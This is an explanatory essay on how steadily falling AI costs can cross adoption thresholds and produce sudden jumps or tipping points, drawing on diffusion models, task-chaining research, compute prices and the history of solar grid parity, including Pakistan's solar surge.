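# When falling AI costs cross thresholds that trigger sudden adoption or misuse

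## What does it mean for a falling cost to cross a threshold?

An economic threshold is the cost at which a technology becomes worth using for a particular user, compared with the best alternative that user has. Take a firm that pays a person $5 to process each invoice. An AI system could do the same work for $6.80 per accepted invoice, a figure that already includes failed attempts, human checking and the expected losses from errors. The firm keeps its clerk. Now let the cost of the AI system fall smoothly by 30% a year. After t years it stands at 6.80 × 0.7^t dollars, which equals $5 when

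t = ln(6.80 / 5) / ln(1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.86 years,

or a little over ten months. At the end of the tenth month the system costs $5.05 per invoice, and at the end of the eleventh $4.90.

The cost fell by about 3% in the eleventh month, as it had in every month before, but this time the drop reversed which of the firm's two options was cheaper. A real firm would probably react more slowly. If it handles 1,000 invoices a month, switching saves it about $100 in the eleventh month, which barely covers the staff time needed to discuss the change. The $5 threshold can also move, since wages change and the clerk may find a faster way to work. The best-known threshold of this kind is grid parity, the point at which electricity from a new source, usually solar, costs no more than electricity from the grid.

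### Crossing, jump and tipping point

A newspaper report that AI has "crossed the threshold" in invoice processing could mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

It could mean only that AI has become cheaper than the alternative for one firm, as above. To show that, an analyst needs the full cost of both options on a given date, for the same work at the same quality. The AI provider's list price is not enough, because checking and rework may cost more than the AI itself. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes this comparison algebraically. It counts the cost of an AI worker as a share of the money spent on training it, plus a running cost, plus an amount that rises with the ability the job demands, and then increases the total with the risk of errors. Comparing this with the risk-adjusted cost of a person gives a break-even level of skill, below which the person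 is cheaper and above which the AI is. The paper assumes its cost curves rather than measuring them in a real office, but it shows how AI can be cheaper than a person for one firm and not for another that pays the same price for the same AI, because their jobs demand different levels of skill.

The newspaper could also mean that the whole trade has suddenly switched to AI. That would be a jump, a rise in total use (or, with misuse, in total harm) that is much faster than the fall in cost that caused it. The cost can cross many firms' thresholds without causing a jump. If a thousand firms all pay exactly $5 per invoice, a 3% fall in cost can cross all their thresholds in the same month. If they pay anything from $1 to $25, a cost falling 30% a year takes nine years to pass them all.

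Evidence of a jump therefore requires data on total use and on cost at constant quality over the same period, and some reason to think the cost drove the use. Fast growth alone is weak evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year. The models also gained new abilities in that year, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the growth came from cheaper use.

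Calling a threshold a tipping point is a stronger claim still. Past a tipping point, adoption causes more adoption, even if the cost stops falling. Suppose so many firms have switched that accounting software no longer supports manual entry. The remaining firms would then have to switch too, even if the AI's cost stayed at $4.90.

Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, trace the term "tipping" to research on American neighbourhoods between the 1940s and the 1970s, which white residents left once the share of black residents passed a certain level, and which rarely changed back. Definitions have since drifted. Some researchers count gradual change as tipping, while others require a feedback, a threshold and a new state that lasts. Krueger and colleagues conclude that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Ice, for example,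 melts abruptly at a fixed temperature but freezes again when the heat goes. A jump in AI use could reverse in the same way, with firms going back to their clerks if the provider raised its price the next year.

So to establish a tipping point, researchers have to find the feedback itself. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026), which covers the literature on climate and society, cites rules for case studies under which fast change is not enough without evidence of the mechanism. Such evidence exists for some technologies. Among Californian households, according to Krueger and colleagues, one more rooftop solar installation raises the probability of another by close to a percentage point, which researchers attribute to greater awareness and lower perceived risk. This shows that some feedback exists, but it may be too weak to sustain adoption without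 falling costs. The cleanest test is whether adoption continues when the cost stops falling or rises, but such cases are rare.

### How technologies spread and get cheaper

Diffusion is the spread of a new technology or practice through a population. The share of people who have adopted it usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Bryan, of the University of Toronto, credits the sociologist Chapin with finding this pattern in several social innovations in 1928, and notes that electricity and the computer took decades to become commonplace in industries that now depend on them. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) lists the usual explanations for the delay, which are that people gain different amounts from the new thing, hold different beliefs about it, hear of it at different times, or are slow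 to act on what they know.

Adoption follows an S-curve whenever adoption dates bunch around an average, with a few people early and a few late. The steep middle is easy to mistake for a jump or a tipping point, and the curve's shape does not show whether cost, news or imitation determined when people adopted.

On an experience curve, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. If the rate is 20%, a product that cost $100 after the first 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. In the invoice example the cost fell as time passed, but on an experience curve it falls only if people buy the product. This is one way adoption can lead to more adoption, since each group of buyers brings the cost closer to the next group's threshold.

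Providers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, works through tasks of several steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question, because it calls a language model repeatedly during a task.

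An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. The Singapore document estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The developer of a closed model can raise its price or shut out a customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither to people who have already downloaded it, and they pay only for the computing.

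### Able to do the task, and worth using for it

In the invoice example, the AI could already do the work, and only the cost prevented its use. Often a system first has to reach a capability threshold, the point at which it can do the task to the required standard. The economic threshold is separate, and a technology can reach either one first.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery where a computer vision system could check the quality of ingredients, a job that takes up about 6% of a baker's work. With five bakers at $48,000 a year each, the owner could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of adapting a system to the job. An industrial bakery could spread that cost over many more workers. Across the American economy, the underlying 2024 study finds that only 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks is for work that firms could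 automate at a profit. The study used 2022 wages and the cost of custom-built systems, so the 23% reflects conditions at that time.

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, AI came close to human performance before it became cheaper than paying a person. Each puzzle shows a few examples of how one small coloured grid is transformed into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a private set of 100 puzzles in December 2024, close to the 77% that an average online worker managed on the test's public puzzles. But o3 used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, which cost about $27 at $80 per million tokens, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's Opus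 4.6 solved 93.0% at $1.88 each.

Compared with the $5 human cost, the AI had crossed the threshold. But Vahdati and colleagues also put the cost of the most efficient leading models at 20 to 40 times that of human effort, which implies a human cost of well under a dollar per puzzle. Compared with that lower figure, the AI was still too expensive. The threshold depends on the alternative as much as on the technology, so two careful analysts can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it has crossed.

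In other cases, the price fell before the quality was adequate. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on the same tasks across several occupations. Agents built on two commercial models cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task on average, 96.2% and 90.4% less than the human workers. An employer saves this money only if the work is good enough to use, and the paper acknowledges that a person may still have to check it.

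With AI, the two thresholds tend to move together. According to Brookings, this is because performance improves fairly predictably with more data and computing, so developers could in principle reach almost any level of performance at some price. If no system can do a given task, the reason may only be that building one would cost too much. On this view, a better method lowers the price of every capability at once, including those so expensive that people had called them impossible.

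The newest AI abilities may still be too expensive to use even as existing ones get cheaper. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used data from METR, which measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, to compare task length with spending. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced, against about $120 for a software engineer, but o3 cost about $350 at the limit of its ability, on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord inferred that the gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying for may keep growing.

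The evidence for that trend is weak. It covers few models, and the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model. The method also divides the spending limit for a task by the task length a model completes half the time. Since the limit must cover the longest successes, the result overstates the cost of an ordinary task.

### Two expectations

Some researchers expect people to adopt or misuse cheap AI suddenly. Software companies can serve new customers without building factories, and a price cut reaches every user on the same day. The clearest such forecast concerns hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a broad expectation among scientists that hacking abilities on the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model much better at hacking than its predecessors, will spread and disrupt cybersecurity "within months". Some of that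 spread would come through open-weight models with ineffective safeguards. AI has already crossed the capability threshold in this case, so the forecast is about how soon the ability becomes cheap and available to anyone.

Others expect adoption to rise gradually. Brookings calculates that some vision tasks are not worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million. Because the range is so wide, each further cost drop of the same percentage makes the same number of additional tasks worth automating. Brookings expects that, after a disruptive first wave of automation, job losses will be smaller than ordinary job turnover and "more gradual than abrupt". Institutions also slow adoption. Sunk investments, habits and established political interests protect existing systems, as Krueger and colleagues describe for energy, and the Singapore document itself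 lists doubts about agents' reliability and security as a leading obstacle to their adoption.

Both forecasts need qualifying. Adoption could be faster in the Brookings calculation if providers sold vision systems as a service to whole industries at competitive prices. The share of pay worth automating would then rise from 23% to as much as 88%, with no improvement in the technology. The hacking forecast is about people who may face few of the delays that slow companies down. A firm that automates its invoices has to satisfy its auditors and answer for every wrong payment, while an attacker who makes a thousand attempts may lose almost nothing on the 990 that fail.

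## How can a smooth fall in cost produce a sudden jump in use?

The simplest model that connects a falling cost to total use comes from the economic historian Paul David, who devised it in the 1960s to explain why farmers in the American Midwest bought mechanical reapers at different dates. Users' economic thresholds differ, and on any date the adopters are the users whose thresholds lie above the current cost. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, wrote the model in one line. If F(c) is the share of users with thresholds below c, the share who have adopted when the cost has fallen to c is

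D = 1 − F(c).

Every firm in this model knows about the technology and correctly calculates whether to adopt it, so a firm that still keeps its clerk is right to do so. Adoption takes time only because the cost takes time to fall below every firm's threshold. David called this a moving equilibrium: at any given cost, no firm has a reason to change its choice, but total use rises as the cost falls.

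### Slow news or high cost

Most economists at the time blamed slow news instead. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reviews the two classic studies. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves, a common type of S-curve, to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in 132 American farming districts. The fit was excellent nearly everywhere, but Griliches gave no reason why adoption should follow that curve. Edwin Mansfield supplied one in 1961, with a model in which news of an innovation passes from adopters to non-adopters like an infection:

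dP/dt = n P (1 − P).

Here P is the share who have adopted, P(1 − P) reflects the chance that a random meeting pairs an adopter with a non-adopter, and n measures how readily such meetings lead to adoption. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% in 4.4/n years. Cost affects adoption only through n, which Mansfield expected to be higher for more profitable innovations. Among the twelve industrial innovations Mansfield studied, the time until half the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

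David doubted that ignorance explained so much delay. Hybrid seed paid off fully only with chemical fertiliser, which could mean buying tanks, digging wells and fighting more weeds. A farmer with little land or no credit could know all about the seed and sensibly refuse it. David also showed that the shape of the adoption curve can't establish whether ignorance caused the delay, because the threshold model can produce a logistic curve too. It does so if thresholds follow a log-logistic distribution (roughly a bell curve in the logarithms) and the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The curve's slope is then the rate at which the cost falls, multiplied by a measure of how tightly the thresholds bunch.

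The two models respond differently to changes in cost. If the cost stops falling when adoption is at 30%, adoption stays at 30% in David's model but continues to 100% by word of mouth in Mansfield's. If the cost halves overnight, many new users adopt at once in David's model, while in Mansfield's adoption only spreads somewhat faster from then on. Real adoption probably involves some of each, but only in David's model can a fall in cost directly cause a jump.

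### How long the climb takes

Thresholds tend to differ by ratios. Some firms in the invoice example pay $1 per invoice and others $25, so it is natural to work with logarithms. Suppose the logarithms of the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the spread of thresholds. Let the cost start at c₀ and fall at a continuous rate of g a year, so that ln c = ln c₀ − gt. The share of adopters after t years is

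A(t) = Φ( (m − ln c₀ + gt) / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adoption reaches 10% when the expression in the outer brackets equals −1.28 and 90% when it equals +1.28. That expression grows by g/s every year, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes

T = 2.56 s / g years.

With s = 1, the user at the 90th percentile accepts a cost thirteen times as high as the user at the 10th. With s = 0.25, the ratio is only 1.9. The table shows how long the rise in use takes in each case.

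| Fall in cost | g | Climb from 10% to 90%, s = 1 | Climb from 10% to 90%, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.105 | 24 years | 6 years |
| 30% a year | 0.357 | 7 years | 1.8 years |
| Tenfold a year | 2.30 | 1.1 years | 3 months |
| Fiftyfold a year | 3.91 | 8 months | 2 months |

The last two rates would be implausible for solar panels or tractors, but the price of a fixed level of language-model performance has at times fallen that fast. Even though the cost falls smoothly and every user follows the same simple rule, adoption can go from marginal to nearly universal within a year if the cost falls very fast or users have similar thresholds.

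The assumption of a normal distribution hardly matters. The constant is 2.42 if the logarithms follow a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, and 2.77 if they spread evenly between two limits. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, reach the same curve without assuming that users differ. In their model, a single typical buyer shifts purchases from an old product to a new one as the new one's relative price falls. The slope of the adoption curve is the yearly rate of price decline times the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the buyer responds to relative prices. An elasticity of about 1.8 reproduces David's model with s = 1. One very price-sensitive buyer therefore produces the same total sales as many buyers with similar thresholds, and researchers cannot distinguish the two cases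 from sales figures alone.

Fast adoption is a jump only if use rises much faster than the cost falls. In the fiftyfold case with s = 1, adoption rises ninefold in eight months while the cost falls thirteenfold. That would feel sudden to anyone living through it, but use has risen no faster than the cost has fallen. With s = 0.25, a 47% fall in cost takes adoption from 10% to 90%, which is a jump however long the fall takes.

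Rapid growth from a tiny base is poor evidence that thresholds cluster, because adoption in nearly any population seems to jump when almost nobody has adopted yet. Even with s = 1, a 63% fall in cost can raise adoption from 0.1% of users to 1.8%, about eighteenfold.

The rate g also has to be the rate at which the full cost per accepted result falls, which can be much slower than the fall in the price of computing. Suppose $1 of the $6.80 per invoice pays a person to check the output and the other $5.80 pays for computing. A tenfold fall in the price of computing cuts the total to $1.58, a little over a fourfold fall. Another tenfold fall only cuts it to $1.06. Firms with thresholds below $1 never adopt unless checking gets cheaper too.

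Thresholds can also rise towards the cost. Stokey describes research by Manuelli and Seshadri on American tractors, whose price fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought them. Farm wages were roughly flat until the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that this made the labour-saving tractor worth buying. In the formula, growth in thresholds adds to g. Buyers of durable equipment, however, may delay adoption past break-even to wait for a lower price.

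### When adopters attract adopters

So far, no user's decision has depended on what the others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied the opposite case, in which only the others' behavior matters. In a crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Granovetter called this number a threshold, but "trigger" is clearer here because it counts people instead of dollars. The triggers run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with trigger 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with trigger 1. Those two set off the person with trigger 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

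If someone with trigger 2 replaces the person with trigger 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two examples. The riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who saw 100 rioters in one square and one in the other would be wrong to conclude that the people in them were very different.

Granovetter's example depends on having exactly one person at each number. Among a million firms, one missing firm would change nothing, though a missing range of triggers could. A smooth distribution can be just as sensitive to small changes. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting in the next period is F(r), the share of people whose trigger is at or below r. The crowd settles where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose triggers follow a normal distribution with an average of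 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about 4 people riot, but with 13, practically the whole crowd does. More variety makes the riot more likely here because it adds people who are ready to start.

Granovetter listed the spread of innovations among the uses of the model, and most technologies fall somewhere between the riot and David's farmers. A firm cares about the cost of processing invoices by AI, and it may accept a higher cost once its auditors, suppliers and new recruits are all used to working that way. To put this into David's model, let b be the amount by which full adoption by others raises the logarithm of a user's acceptable cost. When a share A has adopted, every threshold is higher by a factor of e^(bA), and adoption must satisfy

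A = Φ( (m + bA − ln c) / s ).

Imagine that adoption rises by one percentage point for some accidental reason. The extra adopters raise everyone's threshold a little, which brings in more adopters, by at most b / (s√(2π)) of a percentage point, or 0.40 b/s. If that figure is below one, each wave of newcomers is smaller than the last, the disturbance dies out, and the cost alone determines how many people use the technology. For two different levels of adoption to be stable at the same cost, the figure must exceed one:

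b > √(2π) × s ≈ 2.51 s.

When s = 1, this condition is hard to meet. Other people's adoption has to multiply the acceptable cost by about twelve, so a firm willing to pay $2 per invoice as the only user must be willing to pay almost $25 once everyone else has switched. Few technologies other than telephones and messaging services seem likely to meet this condition. If thresholds cluster, with s = 0.2, others' adoption only has to raise the acceptable cost by 65%.

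Feedback below this level still speeds up adoption. The climb from 10% to 90% takes (2.56 s − 0.8 b) / g years, which is about 31% less time than without feedback when s = 1 and b = 1. However, adoption stops rising when the cost stops falling, so there is no tipping point.

Above the critical level, a smooth fall in cost can produce a true discontinuity in adoption, with a tipping point. For example, when s = 1 and b = 3, universal adoption raises the acceptable cost twentyfold. As the cost falls, adoption climbs gradually to about 27%. The low level of adoption then stops being stable, and the next tiny fall in cost sends adoption to about 90%. After the jump, the cost would have to rise by about 17% before adoption collapsed again.

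The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on the same problem in the 1970s, also assumed a smooth distribution of preferences. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that such a group may have several equilibria. Krueger and colleagues describe a physical counterpart, a bundle of fibres that share a load. When one fibre snaps, the others carry its share. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail without warning. If their strengths vary widely, the stronger ones absorb the extra load and the damage builds up gradually. Between these extremes, the bundle fails in bursts that grow larger as the final collapse approaches.

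Adopters can also help later adopters by lowering the cost itself, as on an experience curve. David describes suppliers who learn by making the new equipment, so their future costs depend on how many people buy today. This feedback weakens as the market grows. Suppose s = 1, each user buys one unit, and the cost falls by 20% with every doubling of total sales. Going from 0.1% of users to 0.2% requires a 19% fall in cost, which the doubling itself produces. Going from 1% to 2% requires a 24% fall, and going from 10% to 20% requires 36%. Beyond the earliest buyers, some other source of cost reduction has to supply the rest.

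### Linked tasks

Users are not the only things that influence one another. Within a firm, whether AI is worth using for one task can depend on whether it does the tasks on either side. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps that are all essential to the product. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to AI, check the result and try again until it passes. AI can also run several steps in a row while the worker checks only the last result, an arrangement the paper calls an AI chain. The expected human time for a chain is

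(time to check the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is the probability that AI gets that step right. A longer chain fails more often, but it saves all the checks in between.

Their worked example has three steps, with the units of time read here as minutes. The first step takes 25 minutes by hand and 25 to check, and AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The middle step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, but AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The last step takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If each step is judged separately, only the last is worth giving to AI, and the whole job takes 35.4 minutes. If AI runs all three steps and the worker checks only the final result, the job takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI does the middle step, even though it usually fails at it, because that step falls between two that it does well.

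Suppose AI's success rate on the middle step rises slowly from zero while the other numbers stay the same. Below about 12%, the worker does the opening and middle steps by hand. Just above 12%, the cheapest arrangement gives both steps to AI, so a slight improvement on a six-minute step shifts 31 minutes of manual work to AI. The firm saves almost nothing at first, because the worker now spends nearly 31 minutes checking the AI's output, so AI use can jump while costs barely change. Savings grow later, as the success rate climbs towards 30% and beyond.

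AI can also improve for a long time with no effect, because one unreliable step keeps a chain of steps from being worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues connect this with the "productivity J-curve", economists' term for the disappointing early returns that often precede the gains from a new technology. Their model counts only the worker's time as a cost, as under a flat subscription, so adoption is triggered by AI's reliability rather than its price. This makes little practical difference, because a more reliable AI at the same price costs less per accepted result.

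The evidence comes from matching lists of work tasks with data on what people use Anthropic's models for. Steps done by AI are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. For many occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, although the pattern also appears in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. This supports the idea that firms adopt AI in blocks, but the data are a snapshot and don't show any firm switching a block over at once.

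Linking steps also makes firms differ more. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm gives AI both of the good steps if they come one after the other, but none of the steps if good and bad ones alternate. Two firms that do the same work in a different order can therefore have very different thresholds. Linking makes each firm's switch larger but spreads out the dates on which firms switch.

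### One organisation or all of them

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* makes the strongest claim that automation must arrive suddenly. Under its threshold theorem, a task passes entirely to AI as soon as AI's risk-adjusted cost drops below a person's, and changes in cost have no effect unless they change which of the two is lower. The paper concludes that workforce composition changes "via discrete jumps", and uses this to explain why organisations often restructure in sudden waves.

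The theorem is correct given its assumptions. The most important one, which the paper states, is that costs are linear, so handing the thousandth invoice to AI saves as much as handing over the first. If awkward invoices cost progressively more to automate, the best arrangement is a mix of AI and human work that shifts gradually as AI gets cheaper. A rule that people must do a minimum share of the work also prevents a complete switch.

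Even with linear costs, the theorem applies only to one organisation and one task. Suppose a thousand organisations each switch completely in a single day, as the theorem predicts, but on different days. With s = 1 and a cost that falls 30% a year, total adoption still takes seven years to go from 10% to 90%. A large company with many different tasks would see the same gradual rise internally. Total adoption jumps only if the thresholds cluster, which the theorem does not cover. Demirer and colleagues similarly find that, under some extra assumptions, their lumpy firms add up to an economy that a standard smooth production function describes.

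The substitution model contains some forces that could move many organisations together. It divides the cost of training an AI system by the number of places that use it, so each new user can lower the price for the rest. Its risk penalty includes legal exposure, which a single regulatory decision could reduce for a whole industry on the same day. The release of a cheaper model has a similar effect. If the full cost halves overnight and users respond at once, adoption with s = 1 jumps from 10% to 28%. However, that jump comes from a sudden fall in cost, so it does not show that smooth falls produce jumps.

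Other parts of the model make a sudden change less likely. In the last theorem, both sides can invest in lowering their own costs, the human side through training or redesigned work. The incentive to invest is greatest when the two costs are close, so the threshold may move down just as AI's cost approaches it. The paper's result that automation never reverses assumes that human costs and the rules stay fixed, so it does not support calling the switch a tipping point.

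### Rising demand for computing as a brake

Most of the feedback above speeds adoption up. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model one that slows it down. Each additional unit of computing takes more resources to supply than the one before, so when more firms use AI, the price of computing rises for all of them. A firm gives a task to AI only if the computing it needs is below a cutoff,

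k* = γ (1 − v) w / p,

where w is the cost of doing the task by hand, v is the fraction of that time that a person still spends on review and correction, γ is the efficiency of AI, and p is the price of computing. Better AI raises the cutoff and brings in more tasks. A higher price lowers it, so doubling p halves k*. Each firm's decision thus depends on how much computing everyone else is using.

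Adding this brake to David's model shows how strong it could be. Suppose demand for computing grows in proportion to adoption, and let η be the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in computing that a 1% higher price brings forth. Between 10% and 90% adoption, use rises ninefold, and the cost has to fall far enough to offset the resulting price increase as well. The climb then takes

T = (2.56 s + 2.2 / η) / g years,

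where g is now the rate at which the cost would fall if demand stayed constant. Esposito and Zhang use η = 1 as their central case. With s = 1 and a cost that falls tenfold a year, the climb takes 2.1 years, up from 1.1. The brake matters most where users are alike. If all of them had exactly the same threshold, David's original model would have them adopt on the same day, limited only by how quickly suppliers could deliver. With the brake at η = 1, it still takes them about eleven months, because the early adopters push the price up to a point where the others prefer to wait. At η = 4 the same process takes under three months.

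In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, the effect of AI on paid working hours depends heavily on how fast AI improves. When AI becomes 50% more efficient overnight and existing businesses need time to expand, hours immediately fall by 4.6%. When the same improvement takes about seven years, hours never fall more than 0.23% below their previous path. American payroll data up to early 2026 rule out the overnight case. They are consistent with the gradual case, but also with AI having had no effect on hours.

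The formula gives an upper estimate of the brake because it treats computing as the whole cost and assumes that one group of users accounts for all the demand. New data centres also weaken the brake by increasing the supply of computing at any given price. A use that takes only a tiny share of the world's computing, as fraud or hacking might, can grow a hundredfold without moving the price.

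## What happened when solar power reached grid parity?

Solar panels have been getting cheaper for half a century, and for much of that time the industry expected sales to take off at grid parity. This makes solar a good test of the threshold models. Worldwide solar use grew fast but did not jump in the decade when most markets were expected to reach parity. Pakistan came much closer to a jump, with solar's share of its electricity nearly tripling in two years when grid power had become very expensive.

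### What a unit of solar electricity costs

Nearly the whole cost of a solar system falls on the day of purchase, while grid customers pay as they go. To compare the two, analysts use the levelised cost of electricity, the constant price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) that would exactly repay the purchase, the upkeep and the interest over the system's life. Breyer (2011), in *PV Market Potential in the Terawatt Scale*, uses a formula that simplifies to

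LCOE = C (a + k) / E, with a = i(1 + i)^N / ((1 + i)^N − 1).

Here C is the price of one kilowatt of capacity, E is the electricity it produces in a year, k is the yearly upkeep as a share of C, i is the interest rate and N is the lifetime in years. The fraction a of C is what the owner must pay each year to clear the debt within N years.

For a household system in 2010, Breyer assumed a price of €2,700 per kilowatt, 6.4% interest, a 25-year life and annual upkeep of 1.5% of the price. The annuity factor a is then 8.1%, and each kilowatt costs about €260 a year. The levelised cost is 17 cents per kWh in a sunny place where a kilowatt yields 1,500 kWh a year, and 35 cents in a cloudy place with half the yield. The interest rate matters almost as much as the sunlight. At the sunny site, the levelised cost is 13 cents if the owner borrows at 3% and 23 cents at 10%.

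The price that solar must match also depends on the type of installation. A rooftop system saves its owner the household tariff, which covers generation, wires, line losses and taxes, while a solar farm earns the wholesale price, which covers only generation. Greentech Media's *Does Grid Parity Matter?*, written when an American tax credit for solar was due to end in 2016, adds that even the wholesale comparison is unfair to gas plants, because operators can switch them on when they need power.

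Pakistan in 2026 shows how far apart the two benchmarks can be. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) puts the cost of rooftop solar at roughly 5 US cents per kWh, or about 14 rupees. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for solar with a battery and for diesel, and Dawn's *Nepra pulls the plug on net-metering* (2026) reports the grid prices.

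| Electricity in Pakistan, 2026 | Rupees per kWh |
|---|---|
| Rooftop solar | about 14 |
| Rooftop solar with a medium battery | about 20 |
| Grid power, before taxes | 37 to 55 |
| Diesel generator | about 120 |
| What utilities pay new solar owners for surplus power | 10 to 11 |

Rooftop solar costs between a quarter and two-fifths of the grid tariff, yet more than the utilities pay for energy. It is well past one parity and short of the other on the same day. (A large solar farm would produce more cheaply than a roof, so its position would be better than the table suggests.)

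Breyer defines a separate benchmark, "fuel parity", at which solar power becomes cheaper than power from fossil-fuel stations. Countries can reach grid parity and fuel parity in either order. Germany and Spain, where household electricity is expensive, were expected to reach grid parity first, and Saudi Arabia and India to reach fuel parity first.

### The forecast and its critics

Breyer worked on this forecast at Q-Cells, a German manufacturer of solar cells. The method was to find the year in which the cost of solar would fall to the price of electricity in each market. In the forecast, the cost of solar fell by about 8% a year, based on an experience curve in which each doubling of total output cut the cost by 20% and output grew 30% a year. Electricity prices rose by 1% to 5% a year, fastest where they were lowest. Breyer and Gerlach later applied this method to 305 market segments in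 more than 150 countries, with 98% of the world's population (Breyer, 2012). They forecast that one market after another would reach parity through the 2010s, until 75–90% of the global electricity market was open to solar.

The 2011 paper predicted that solar would reach grid parity first in Cyprus, Italy, the Caribbean and West Africa. By 2020, solar power would cost less than the household tariff in more than 80% of the market in Europe, the Americas and Asia. Breyer expected between 600 and 1,600 GW of panels worldwide by then, compared with 110 GW in an International Energy Agency scenario.

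By most counts, the world had between 700 and 800 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2020, within Breyer's range and far above the agency's scenario. But Breyer had also estimated that at least 2,800 GW would be economically worthwhile by then, so people had built less than a third of that. Capacity had grown by about 34% a year since 2010. In the fifteen years before 2010, when solar nearly always needed subsidies, production had grown by about 45% a year. If reaching grid parity had caused a sudden rise in demand, growth should have sped up.

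In *Reconsidering solar grid parity* (2010), Chi-Jen Yang pointed out that few households had bought solar water heaters, even though these simpler devices were already cheaper than grid power in many places. Households held back because the technology was unfamiliar and the upfront cost was high. Yang expected the same obstacles to hold back solar panels even at grid parity, and thought their rapid growth would last only as long as governments kept expanding their support.

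One of Greentech Media's four reasons for playing down grid parity was that it isn't a single threshold. Whether solar has reached it depends on which grid price an analyst picks, whether subsidies count and how long the panels are assumed to last. The Pakistani prices support this.

Another objection was that parity would not arrive everywhere at once, since sunlight, electricity tariffs and installation costs vary so much that one house can be past parity while its neighbour is not. Breyer's own forecast spread the dates over a decade, so the two sides hardly disagreed on this point. But where tariffs rise steeply for everyone in a country, many customers can reach parity within a few years.

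Greentech Media also correctly argued that owners can't know whether they have reached parity until they retire the system, twenty or thirty years later. Someone who locks in a price of 10 cents for twenty years loses if grid power falls to 8. Pakistani owners faced a related risk in 2026, when the regulator cut what they earned from surplus power. These risks matter much less to a household that recovers its money in three years than to one that needs fifteen.

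The last reason was that people overestimated how much demand parity would create. At parity a household saves no money by switching, yet it still has to arrange a site visit, put up with building work and perhaps postpone a new kitchen. In the article's forecast, solar's mass market would be "driven by cost savings, not cost parity". Of the four reasons, this one matters most for predicting a jump in adoption, and it applies even to diligent, well-informed households.

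### Why it can pay to wait

Suppose a solar system costs K today and saves its owner S a year, indefinitely. The interest rate is r, and the price of systems falls at rate g. At break-even, the yearly saving equals the interest on the purchase, so S = rK.

Now compare buying today with buying a year from now. A household that waits loses a year's saving, S. It gains rK in interest on the money it has not yet spent, and about gK because the system will be cheaper. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as S is less than the sum of the two gains, and the household should buy once

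S ≥ (r + g) K.

Calculus gives the same answer. A purchase at time T is worth e^(−rT) (S/r − K e^(−gT)) today. This value is greatest when S equals (r + g) times the price at that time, K e^(−gT).

If the discount rate (r) is 5% and solar prices fall 10% a year (g), buying now beats waiting only once the annual saving reaches 15% of the price, a payback of 6.7 years. At parity, when buying only breaks even, the payback is 20 years. The price therefore has to fall by another two-thirds after parity, which takes about eleven years. If a country reached parity in 2012, buyers who waited for the best time would buy in about 2023.

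Panel wear changes the result little. If the owner replaces the system every 25 years at the going price, the required payback is 6.5 years. The rule also holds when tariffs rise steadily, because S is the saving in the year of purchase, and rising tariffs only make that year come sooner.

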